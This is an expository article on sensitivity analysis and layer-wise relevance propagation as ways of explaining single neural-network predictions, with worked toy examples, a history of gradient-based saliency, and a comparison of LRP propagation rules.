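# Sensitivity analysis and layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining neural network predictions in images, text and human action recognition

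## Explaining a prediction by its inputs

Sensitivity analysis (SA) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are methods that explain a single prediction of a trained neural network by giving each input a score for its part in that prediction. The inputs are pixels in a photograph and words in a document, and they may be blocks of a frame in a video. SA scores an input by how strongly the network's output would change if that input changed a little. LRP divides the output itself among the inputs, working backwards through the network.

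Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave four reasons for wanting such explanations. The first is verification, for which they retell the case of a model for pneumonia risk that rated patients with asthma and heart problems as less likely to die than healthy people. These patients did die less often in the data, because doctors watched them more closely, so a hospital that trusted the model's rating would have put them in danger. Explanations also help developers find and repair a model's weaknesses, and help scientists learn from patterns that a model has picked up. The fourth reason is legal. Someone refused a loan by a bank's system may want to know why, and according to the paper, European law already grants a "right to explanation". The paper then compares SA and LRP on images, text documents and videos of human actions, although for the videos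 it shows only LRP heatmaps. It firmly favours LRP, but Samek and Müller were not neutral judges, since they had helped introduce the method two years earlier.

### What a trained classifier computes

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns one number for each class it can recognise. For example, a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels enters the network as 30,000 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*).

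Between input and output lie layers of neurons. A neuron is a small formula. It multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a nonlinear function σ. The result is the neuron's activation. For a neuron k,

aₖ = σ(Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ),

where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the layer below, wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection from j to k, and bₖ is the bias. A very common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without some such nonlinearity there would be no point in having many layers, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum.

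The last layer has one neuron per class, and each neuron's value is the score for its class, written f(x). Most classifiers convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The class score is usually better for explanations because each probability depends on the scores of all classes, so the probability of "cat" can rise merely because the score of "dog" fell.

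During training, an algorithm adjusts a network's weights and biases in many small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on labelled examples. The result is a list of numbers that nobody can read as a reason for a prediction. Hanada trains a deliberately tiny network, with two hidden layers of four neurons each, to recognise handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels, and it is right more than 80% of the time. Even this network has 3,192 weights and 18 biases. AlexNet, which made deep learning famous in image recognition in 2012, has 60 million parameters.

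SA, like training, relies on derivatives. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the class score changes when input i changes and all other inputs stay fixed. The partial derivatives for all inputs form the gradient. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute the gradient in one sweep from the output down to the input. At each neuron, the sweep multiplies the derivative arriving from above by the slope of σ and then by the weight of each connection leading down. If a neuron feeds several neurons above it, the sweep adds the values that come down from them. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so the signal passes through active neurons and stops at inactive ones. Training uses the sweep to find the derivative of the error with respect to the weights, whereas an explanation needs the derivative of the class score with respect to the inputs.

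For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 3), and a class score f = 3h₁ + 5h₂. For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the score is 3. In the backward pass, h₁ contributes (3, −3) to the gradient. The other neuron contributes nothing, despite its larger weight, because it is off. The gradient is therefore (3, −3), and it stays the same as long as neither neuron switches on or off. More generally, a ReLU network behaves as a linear model around almost any given input.

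Most of the image classifiers researchers used to test SA and LRP are convolutional networks. In a fully connected layer, every neuron connects to every neuron in the layer below. A convolutional layer instead slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. The output is a map of where a pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs. Later layers apply filters to the maps of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger patterns. Pooling layers between them shrink the maps. Max-pooling, for instance, keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, and backpropagation then sends the signal back to that one neuron. The same design works on text if the filter slides along a row of words. The neuron formula still applies, because a convolutional layer is an ordinary layer in which most connections are missing and the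 remaining ones share their weights.

### Attributions and heatmaps

An attribution is a set of scores that describe how each input contributed to one prediction. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define it formally in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. For a network with N inputs and C outputs, one picks a target output c, and the method returns N numbers, which are the contributions of the N inputs to that output. The target is usually the class that the network predicted, but it can be another class. For example, one can ask which parts of an image of a handwritten 3 are evidence for or against a 9.

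A heatmap is an attribution drawn over the image, text or video it describes. If the attribution scores can be positive or negative, red commonly marks inputs that raised the class score and blue marks those that lowered it. Drawing a heatmap for a colour photograph requires merging the three scores at each pixel into one.

Explaining a single prediction is different from describing what a model has learned in general. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, call the general task interpretation and the particular one explanation. A standard technique for interpretation is activation maximisation, which searches for the input to which the network assigns the highest probability of a class. In its simplest form it yields mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour. Such an image may show something about how the network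 represents the class "bicycle", but little about a particular photograph. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, point out that wheels and a handlebar may be typical features of a bicycle but hidden in a given picture. If the network still correctly classifies the picture as a bicycle, it must have relied on something else, perhaps another part of the bike or the presence of a cyclist.

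Here, "sensitivity analysis" (SA) always means explaining a single prediction. In engineering, the term can also refer to using derivatives to screen which variables matter across a whole simulation model. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) distinguishes the two uses.

### Two questions about one prediction

For an image classified as a car, Montavon and colleagues distinguish the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" from "what makes this image a car?" SA addresses the first question, scoring each input by the size of the partial derivative with respect to it, often squared. LRP belongs to a family of methods that address the second by decomposing the output. Their scores are meant to add up to f(x), so each one is a share of the actual class score.

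Samek, Wiegand and Müller illustrate the difference with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. They argue that SA would highlight the flowers because changing those pixels in the right way would reveal more of the rooster and raise the score. But the flowers are not evidence of a rooster. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, make the same point about a scooter in a street, where SA gave high scores to stretches of empty road. They interpret this to mean that something shaped like a motorbike in those places would have increased the score for "scooter". That is plausible, but it is an after-the-fact interpretation of the heatmap. The high scores could also be noise in the gradient, and this example alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

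For a linear model f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the partial derivative with respect to xᵢ is the weight wᵢ, so sensitivity analysis (SA) gives input i the score wᵢ² (or |wᵢ|, depending on the variant). The obvious decomposition of the prediction gives it the score wᵢxᵢ, the term that input i adds to the sum. The SA score does not depend on the input's value, so it is the same for every image, whether or not the feature is present. It also discards the sign of the weight.

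Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so C is $115,000.

| | Weight | Amount invested | SA score (weight squared) | Share of the output (weight × value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment 1 | 1.05 | $100,000 | 1.1 | $105,000 |
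| Investment 2 | 10 | $1,000 | 100 | $10,000 |

The SA column and the shares give opposite rankings, and both are correct. The SA column is useful for deciding where to invest another dollar, while the shares show where the $115,000 came from.

The same example shows that SA scores depend on the choice of units, and shares on the choice of zero. If we record the first investment in thousands of dollars, its weight becomes 1,050 and its SA score rises above a million, while its share remains $105,000. If we record the second investment as the amount above a customary $1,000, its SA score stays the same, but its value and share become zero and the $10,000 moves into a constant that belongs to no input. The choice of units is mostly harmless for pixels, since they all use the same scale. The choice of zero matters more, because where zero stands for black, a black pixel gets no share of a linear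 model's output, however much the decision depended on that spot being dark.

In nonlinear networks, the answers to the two questions can differ even more. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one input whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so SA gives the input a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 instead of 1 if the input were 0. The score correctly describes the effect of small changes but doesn't explain where the output came from.

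Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that for piecewise linear models, including ReLU networks, no set of scores with one number per input can serve both purposes in general. Their first requirement is that inputs in the same linear region of the network get the same scores, since the output reacts to changes in the same way throughout the region. Their second is that the output can be recovered from the scores and the input. A linear model with D inputs has D weights and a bias, so D scores cannot hold all D + 1 numbers.

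The function f = x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1), which is similar to their own example, shows the conflict. Its gradient is (2, 1) at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), so x₁ matters more at both points by sensitivity. At the first point, the x₁ term contributes 1 to the output and the x₂ term contributes 1.5. At the second, they contribute 6 and 4. By share of the output, then, x₂ matters more at the first point and x₁ matters more at the second. So when SA and LRP disagree about an image, the disagreement alone is not evidence that either is wrong.

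The right question depends on the purpose. Ancona and colleagues recommend sensitivities for finding the smallest change that would alter a prediction, and contributions for explaining the existing prediction. The rejected loan applicant might reasonably want both. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones, which is confusing because both concern a single prediction.

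### What a heatmap can be expected to look like

Samek, Binder and colleagues warn against judging a heatmap by whether it highlights the object, because a heatmap "always represents the classifier's view" and is not a segmentation mask (an outline of the object). Their example is a handwritten 3. A mask would colour in the whole digit, but much of a 3 is also part of an 8, so the mask would not show what distinguishes the two. The heatmap they consider informative marks the horizontal bar in the middle and the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke. Relevant evidence can also lie outside the object. When Samek, Montavon and colleagues compared the relevance inside and outside the box around the object, they found that context mattered little for aeroplanes and sheep and much more for chairs and sofas.

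A faithful heatmap may look absurd. Hanada imagines a training set with a few white dogs and no white cats, from which a network learns to associate white with dogs. The network then classifies a white cat as a dog, and the correct explanation is a heatmap that highlights the white fur. A viewer who expected to see the ears and snout highlighted might blame the explanation method for the network's error. Ancona and colleagues note that people tend to favour explanations that match their expectations, and so may prefer a neat outline of the animal to a heatmap that better reflects what the network did.

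## Sensitivity analysis from the 1990s to image saliency maps

### Ranking the inputs of small networks

Researchers were computing the derivatives of neural networks with respect to their inputs by the 1990s, though not always to explain anything. Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek (1995), in *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability*, wanted to know which of several trained networks would do best on new data. They suspected that a network whose output swings at small changes of the input has fitted the noise in its training examples. Their networks had one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, whose activations lie between 0 and 1. The derivative of such a network is short enough to write out:

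∂f/∂xᵢ = s · Σₕ wᵢₕ · aₕ(1 − aₕ) · vₕ

Here wᵢₕ is the weight from input i to hidden neuron h, aₕ(1 − aₕ) is the slope of the sigmoid at that neuron's activation aₕ, vₕ is the weight from h to the output, and s is the slope of the output neuron.

Dimopoulos and colleagues squared these derivatives and summed them over all inputs and training examples to get one number per network. They trained 50 networks on each of four curve-fitting tasks and compared this number with the error on held-out data. The correlation was 0.09 on one task and 0.87 on another. An index that also used second derivatives did better, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.96. Each network had only one input, so the derivatives could not be used to rank inputs by importance.

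To rank the inputs, one sums the squared derivatives for each input over the examples. Ecologists called this the PaD method, for "partial derivatives". *Orthodontic Treatment Planning based on Artificial Neural Networks* applies it to 24 features and 302 cases. In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek (2003) tried PaD and six other methods on networks that predicted the density of brown trout nests from habitat features. They found PaD the most useful because it gave the most complete results.

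But nobody knew how much each habitat feature really mattered, so there was no correct ranking to compare with. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, raised this objection and repeated the comparison on simulated data, in which they had set the relationships themselves. A method based on the raw connection weights reached an average similarity of 0.92 with the true ranking, while the other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. This test is fairer, but it still doesn't separate the method's errors from the network's. If a network has learned the wrong relationship, a method that describes the network correctly scores poorly.

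### Explanation vectors for single predictions

A ranking over a whole data set can be wrong for a particular case. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, therefore took the gradient at one input and called it an explanation vector. Müller, who later helped introduce LRP, was a co-author. The group differentiated the probability of a class, not its score, and kept the signs. With two classes, a positive entry means that a small increase in that feature would make the positive class more probable. For classifiers that output only a label, they fitted a smooth approximation to the labels and took its gradient.

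For their main test, Baehrens and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. They then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 other compounds. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures promote mutations and five counteract them. The gradients were mostly positive for nine of the ten and negative for all five. When all 142 substructures were ranked by average gradient, those nine came near the top and the five protective ones had a mean rank of 138. The tenth harmful substructure occurs in very few compounds, so the model had little chance to learn about it.

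The steroids in the data show why it helps to explain single cases. A substructure called an epoxide usually makes a compound more likely to cause mutations, and the gradients for most compounds reflected this. For almost all steroids with an epoxide, however, the gradient was just below zero. Chemists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not have this effect in steroids, but nobody had given the model that rule. This is better evidence for the method than a plausible-looking heatmap, because the gradients could be compared with laboratory findings. The method also suited the question, since chemists who modify a compound want to know what a change would do.

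Baehrens and colleagues also explained how a classifier told handwritten 2s from 8s. For some of the 2s, the explanation vector marked missing strokes that would have turned the digit into an 8. They noted that at the centre of a cluster of examples, where the class probability peaks, the gradient is zero and the explanation is empty. Second derivatives can still reveal which features matter there, but not where the probability is completely flat.

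### Saliency maps for photographs

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to large image classifiers. They used a network trained on 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 classes. They argued that, close to a given image, the class score is approximately a linear function of the pixels, with the gradient as its weights. Pixels with large weights need to change least to affect the score most. They computed the gradient in a single backward pass, took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and called the result a saliency map.

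They then used the maps to locate objects in a public competition. They took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object and the lowest 30% as samples of the background. A colour segmentation algorithm classified the remaining pixels, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. With five guesses per image, the error rate was 46.4%. The winner had 29.9%, but it was trained on the positions of objects, whereas Simonyan's network was trained only on class labels. Their own entry of the year before, which did use positions, had an error rate of 50.0%. So the maps do tend to highlight the object, but it is harder to tell how much of the result is due to them, because the segmentation algorithm also contributed. Finding the object also doesn't show that the network relied on the highlighted pixels.

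### What the scores measure

SA turns derivatives into scores in several ways:

- absolute: Rᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|
- squared: Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²
- colour-channel norm: Rₚ = ‖(∂f/∂r, ∂f/∂g, ∂f/∂b)‖, where r, g and b are the colour values of pixel p

The absolute and squared forms always rank inputs in the same order, although squaring exaggerates the differences. The choice of norm can change the order. For example, a pixel with derivatives (5, 0, 0) ranks above one with (4, 4, 4) if the score is the largest value, as in Simonyan's maps, but below it under the Euclidean norm, where the scores are 5 and 6.9.

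The squared scores have a simple sum, which Montavon and colleagues point out:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² = ‖∇f(x)‖²

The length of the gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖, is the steepest rate at which the score can rise from the input x. SA therefore also divides up a quantity, but that quantity is the function's local variation rather than its value, f(x).

All three forms discard the sign, so an input that would raise the score looks the same as one that would lower it. This may matter little for photographs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ordinary photographs, and it suggests a possible reason. Brightening a ball makes it stand out more if it is white on a dark background but less if it is dark on a white one, so the sign depends on whether the ball is lighter or darker than its background. Losing the sign is more serious in text, where a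 word can count for or against a topic.

A toy network, which will also serve for LRP, makes all this easy to check by hand. It has three inputs, two hidden neurons and one class score:

- inputs: x = (2, 1, 0)
- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1
- f = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5

Both hidden neurons are active, so the backward pass goes through both. The first input gets 2·1 − 1·1 = 1, the second gets 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, and the third gets 2·3 = 6.

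| Input | Value | Derivative | Squared score | Share of the total | Score f if the input were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 2 |
| x₂ | 1 | 3 | 9 | 20% | 2 |
| x₃ | 0 | 6 | 36 | 78% | 5 |

The third input ranks first by a wide margin, although it is absent. This ranking correctly describes how the score would change, since raising x₃ from 0 to 0.1 lifts the score from 5 to 5.6, more than the same increase in either other input would. But it doesn't explain where the score of 5 came from, and LRP's basic rule assigns x₃ no relevance. The derivative also understates the first input's contribution. It is small because the input's effects through the two hidden neurons partly cancel, yet setting the input to zero would lower the score from 5 to 2.

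The third input corresponds to the flowers in front of the rooster, which Samek and colleagues expect SA to highlight because changing them could uncover more of the bird. This argument has a gap, because uncovering the bird means repainting many pixels in the right colours, whereas a derivative describes a tiny change to one pixel. In the toy network, the derivative also predicts the effect of a large change, because the score keeps rising at the same rate as x₃ grows. In a deep network, making a petal slightly redder may not change the score at all. The rooster is only a thought experiment. The missing strokes of the 2s are better evidence that the effect occurs, although those gradients came from a smooth substitute for the classifier.

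### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

SA heatmaps of photographs tend to look like scattered dots, partly because of the ReLU. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps where the input crosses from one linear region to the next. Montavon and colleagues show this with a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. The output changes continuously, but the gradient is (1, 0) when x₁ is slightly larger and (0, 1) when x₂ is, so a tiny change can move the whole score from one input to the other.

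*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) showed that depth makes this worse in untrained networks with random weights. The gradient is a sum over the paths from input to output that pass only through active neurons. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that a typical input activates half the neurons in each layer, and that two typical inputs have a quarter of the neurons active in common. At each layer, then, only half of the paths that are active for one input are also active for the other. The correlation between the two gradients therefore falls as 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers, and is about 0.001 after ten layers. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, slow the decline to about 1/√L if the network also rescales its layers suitably. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem.

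It doesn't remove it. Smilkov and colleagues took a trained photo classifier and moved gradually from one photograph to a copy with noise too faint to see. The network classified every image on the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply. They conjectured that much of the noise in heatmaps comes from such meaningless local variations. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients:

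M(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. A noise level of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, the maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare with, so they judged this by eye, which is weak evidence of faithfulness.

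The average gradient over noisy copies of an input is the gradient of their average score, so SmoothGrad measures the sensitivity of a slightly blurred version of the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this loses some local precision. It also takes about 50 backward passes instead of one. SmoothGrad smooths out the jumps in the gradient, but it still measures sensitivity. In the toy network, faint noise switches neither hidden neuron off, so the average gradient is still (1, 3, 6) and the absent input still ranks first.

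According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), it remains uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or is a limitation of the method. Backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, so the fluctuations are in the function itself, but it is unclear whether they have any bearing on how the network tells a gazelle from a goat.

### Checking sensitivities against known equations

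The case for SA is strongest when the question is how the output changes with the input. Its scores have an exact definition, and anyone can check them by changing an input slightly. Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if their layers are arranged differently. SA requires choosing only the norm and the units of the inputs, whereas LRP requires choosing a propagation rule. SA did worse than LRP in later tests on images and text, but those tests delete or replace inputs, which is a much larger change than a derivative describes.

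Weather forecasters have long used the same quantity under the name of adjoint sensitivity, to find out which features of today's atmosphere most affect tomorrow's storm. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used this connection to test explanations against a system with known sensitivities. They chose the Lorenz-63 system, a classic model of chaos with three variables:

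dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system's state circles around one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Near the crossing, a small difference in the starting point can determine which lobe comes next. Higgs and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and its predictions were almost perfect (R² = 0.9999). They also used the equations alone to compute how each variable of the future state depends on each variable of the present one. This gave them nine true sensitivities at each of 500 test points to compare with the network's gradients.

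For methods that divide up the output, including LRP, the true sensitivities would be the wrong standard. Higgs and colleagues therefore built two further references from the same equations, one of which multiplies each sensitivity by the value of the variable. Each family of methods agreed best with its own reference:

| | Own reference | Another family's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on sign | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
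| Correlation of magnitudes | 0.86–0.99 (without LRP's z-plus rule) | 0.19–0.33 |

SA therefore did best on the true sensitivities, but this doesn't make it better than LRP, which measures something else. With signs included, the SA scores had almost no correlation with those of LRP and related methods (−0.08 to 0.02). The choice of LRP rule also changed the explanation considerably. The epsilon and gamma rules both had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient × input, compared with 0.68 for the z-plus rule.

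More surprisingly, the network's explanations matched the physics worst inside the lobes, where its forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues explain that small errors hardly grow there, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still predict well. Near the crossing, errors grow quickly, so a good forecast requires the right sensitivities. SA computes the network's derivatives exactly, so the mismatch inside the lobes arises because the network has learned the dynamics imperfectly.

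Lorenz-63 is an easy case because it has only three variables and exact equations, whereas full-scale weather models can be checked only approximately. Higgs and colleagues report two such checks, with mixed results. For the storm Xynthia, the gradients of an AI model and the sensitivities of a physical model highlighted the same narrow band of moisture. In a separate comparison, the AI model GraphCast overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold.

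## Layer-wise relevance propagation and its rules

### A set of constraints

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, published by Bach, Binder and colleagues in 2015, introduced LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm. Any procedure that meets the constraints counts as LRP, and two such procedures can give different scores. For example, when Higgs and colleagues switched from one LRP rule to another, their explanations of the same forecasts changed considerably.

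The constraints concern messages between neurons. During a prediction, neuron j adds its activation times the connection weight, zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ, to the sum at neuron k in the layer above. During an explanation, relevance flows down the same connection, and Rⱼ←ₖ is the amount that neuron k hands to neuron j. Bach and colleagues require the following:

- The output neuron starts with the class score, f(x), as its relevance.
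- A neuron hands down exactly as much as it has: Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ.
- A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages from above: Rⱼ = Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ.

It follows that relevance neither appears nor disappears on the way down, so every layer has the same total. This is conservation:

f(x) = … = Σₖ Rₖ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ

Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample that conservation is not enough. Suppose a model adds up one term per input, f(x) = t₁ + t₂ + …, and we give each input a part of f(x) in proportion to the size of its term, ignoring the sign:

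Rᵢ = f(x) · |tᵢ| / Σⱼ |tⱼ|

If the terms are 6 and −1, the score is 5 and the inputs get 4.29 and 0.71. These add up to 5, as they should, but the second input looks like evidence for the class although it lowered the score. This formula gives every input a relevance with the same sign as f(x), so no input can count against the prediction. It is more sensible to give each input its own term, 6 and −1, plus an equal share of any bias.

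Bach and colleagues considered adding further constraints, such as requiring that a neuron with a larger positive contribution never receive a smaller message. They left such constraints out of the definition, although their own formulas satisfy this one. The fact that a heatmap adds up to f(x) does not make it more credible, because the procedure guarantees this sum whether or not it divides the relevance sensibly.

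LRP was designed with yes-or-no classifiers in mind, where a score of zero means that the model is undecided. Positive relevance is then evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it. A network with 1,000 classes has no such zero point. Adding 10 to all its class scores would not change any of the probabilities, but LRP would have 10 more units of relevance to distribute.

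### The backward pass

LRP first runs an ordinary prediction and stores the activation of every neuron. The user then picks a class. The output neuron for that class gets its score before the softmax as its relevance, and all other output neurons get zero. For a misclassified image, starting from the correct class instead of the predicted one can show which pixels counted towards the correct class.

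From there, relevance moves down one layer at a time. The simplest propagation rule, LRP-0, divides it in proportion to the contributions:

Rⱼ←ₖ = (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

Here zₖ = Σⱼ zⱼₖ + bₖ is the sum at neuron k before the ReLU.

The toy network from the discussion of SA has the inputs x = (2, 1, 0), the hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃) = 3 and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1, and the class score f = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5. The hidden neurons contribute 6 and −1 to the score, so these are their relevances. The sum at h₁ consists of 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so its relevance of 6 splits into 4 and 2. The sum at h₂ consists of 2 and −1, so its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for x₁ and +1 for x₂, which is positive because x₂ reduces the activation of a neuron that lowers the score. Adding up the messages to each input gives the relevances (2, 3, 0). The third input is zero and receives no relevance, although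 it had 78% of the total under SA.

The ReLU needs no rule of its own because relevance passes through it unchanged. An inactive neuron receives no relevance, since it contributed nothing to the layer above. The procedure uses no derivatives, so it also works for discontinuous activation functions, as Bach and colleagues pointed out.

In max-pooling layers, Bach and colleagues gave all the relevance to the neuron with the largest activation, while Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing it in proportion to the activations. If two neighbouring activations are 5.0 and 4.9, the winner-take-all rule gives all the relevance to one neuron, and a tiny change in the image can move it all to the other. Proportional division splits it almost in half, so the explanation changes smoothly. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the ordinary rules apply.

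Many networks also contain batch normalisation, which after training only rescales and shifts activations by constants. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues describe the usual treatment, which is to merge these constants into the weights and biases of the neighbouring layer before running LRP.

At the input layer, each pixel of a colour photograph has three relevance scores, one per colour channel, and LRP adds them up. A pixel with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1 gets 0.7. Adding the scores preserves the total relevance. Unlike SA, it doesn't require choosing a norm, a choice that could change the pixel ranking.

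Biases complicate conservation because a bias is part of a neuron's sum but has no input below it to receive its share of the relevance. If a neuron has contributions of 2 and 1 and a bias of +1, its sum is 4. With 4 units of relevance, LRP-0 passes 2 and 1 to the neurons below, and 1 stays with the bias. With a bias of −1, the sum is 2, and if the neuron has 2 units of relevance, LRP-0 again passes down 2 and 1, which is one unit more than the neuron had. Bach and colleagues describe this as the bias absorbing or injecting relevance, and they suggest spreading the difference over the inputs if necessary.

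Another option is to leave the bias out of the denominator. Montavon and colleagues set the bias to zero in their code for the z-plus rule, so all the relevance goes to the neurons below. In the example of the 1,000-class network, if the extra 10 points come from biases in the last layer, LRP-0 leaves them with those biases, whereas code that drops the biases distributes the points over the image's pixels, which did not produce them.

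The procedure takes about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass. For each layer, Montavon and colleagues compute the sums zₖ, divide each neuron's relevance by its sum, pass the quotients down with the standard backpropagation routine and multiply the results by the activations. Samek and colleagues give a speed of hundreds of explanations per second on a graphics processor.

### What each rule is for

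LRP-0 treats positive and negative contributions alike and has no parameters. It works poorly when large contributions cancel. For example, if a neuron with one unit of relevance receives contributions of 100 and −99, it passes 100 units down to one neighbour and −99 to the other. These messages still add up to 1, but the heatmap fills with large scores of opposite sign. Bach and colleagues noted that the messages can grow without limit as the sum of the contributions approaches zero.

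The **epsilon rule** adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this:

Rⱼ←ₖ = zⱼₖ / (zₖ ± ε) · Rₖ

The constant has the same sign as zₖ, so it moves the denominator away from zero. With ε = 1, the messages in the example shrink to 50 and −49.5. The constant removes much of the relevance from neurons whose inputs nearly cancel and little from neurons with a large sum, which makes the heatmap sparser and less noisy. The removed relevance does not reach any input. In the toy network, ε = 1 removes a sixth of the relevance at the output, a quarter at h₁ and half at h₂. The inputs get (1.67, 1.67, 0), so a third of the score is missing.

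Such a large ε is unusual. Samek and colleagues used 0.001 to explain a recurrent network. How much relevance a given ε removes depends on the typical size of the sums, so a value that suits one network may be too large for another.

The **alpha-beta rule** avoids small denominators by dividing the positive and negative contributions separately:

Rⱼ←ₖ = (α · zⱼₖ⁺ / zₖ⁺ − β · zⱼₖ⁻ / zₖ⁻) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

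The superscripts + and − mark positive and negative contributions and their sums. With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, a neuron with one unit of relevance passes 2 units to its supporting inputs and −1 to its opposing ones. Samek and colleagues, in their 2016 overview, write that this setting produces sharp heatmaps that also show contradicting evidence. But the user has to choose how much weight to give negative contributions, and nothing in the network determines the right value.

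The signs in this formula often confuse readers. Bach and colleagues put a plus in front of β and required α + β = 1, and some later papers do the same. In that notation, the setting α = 2, β = 1 becomes α = 2, β = −1. The plus sign also allows α = β = ½, which Bach and colleagues use to illustrate their formula. This setting would give both hidden neurons of the toy network a relevance of +2.5, even though h₂ lowered the score, so it has the same fault as their counterexample.

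Conservation also requires a neuron to receive both positive and negative contributions. In the toy network, α = 2 and β = 1 give h₁ a relevance of 10 and h₂ a relevance of −5. No input contributes negatively to h₁, so nothing offsets the doubled positive part, and h₁ passes down 20 instead of 10. The inputs receive relevances of (3.33, 11.67, 0), which total three times the class score. A program can avoid this by using α = 1 at neurons without negative contributions.

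The **z-plus rule** is the special case α = 1, β = 0:

Rⱼ←ₖ = (zⱼₖ⁺ / zₖ⁺) · Rₖ

It has no parameter and is very stable, since positive numbers cannot cancel. Deep Taylor decomposition, which derives some LRP rules from a Taylor expansion at each neuron, also justifies it theoretically. The excitation backprop method uses the same formula. In the toy network, h₁ gets all 5 units because h₂ contributed negatively, and the inputs get (3.33, 1.67, 0).

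The drawback is that negative evidence disappears. If the class score is positive, no input can get a score below zero, which is worryingly close to the counterexample. The z-plus rule is somewhat better because it gives an opposing neuron zero rather than a positive share. But a viewer still can't tell an input that counted against the class from one that had no effect.

The **gamma rule**, which dates from 2019, is a compromise. It increases the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ and then divides the relevance as LRP-0 does:

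Rⱼ←ₖ = aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) · Rₖ

The rule is the same as LRP-0 when γ = 0 and approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows. Intermediate values keep some negative relevance but make it less likely that a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. The user has to choose γ, and the choice can change how the inputs compare. In the toy network, γ = 0.25 gives the first two inputs nearly equal scores of 2.56 and 2.44, while γ = 1 gives the first a clearly higher score.

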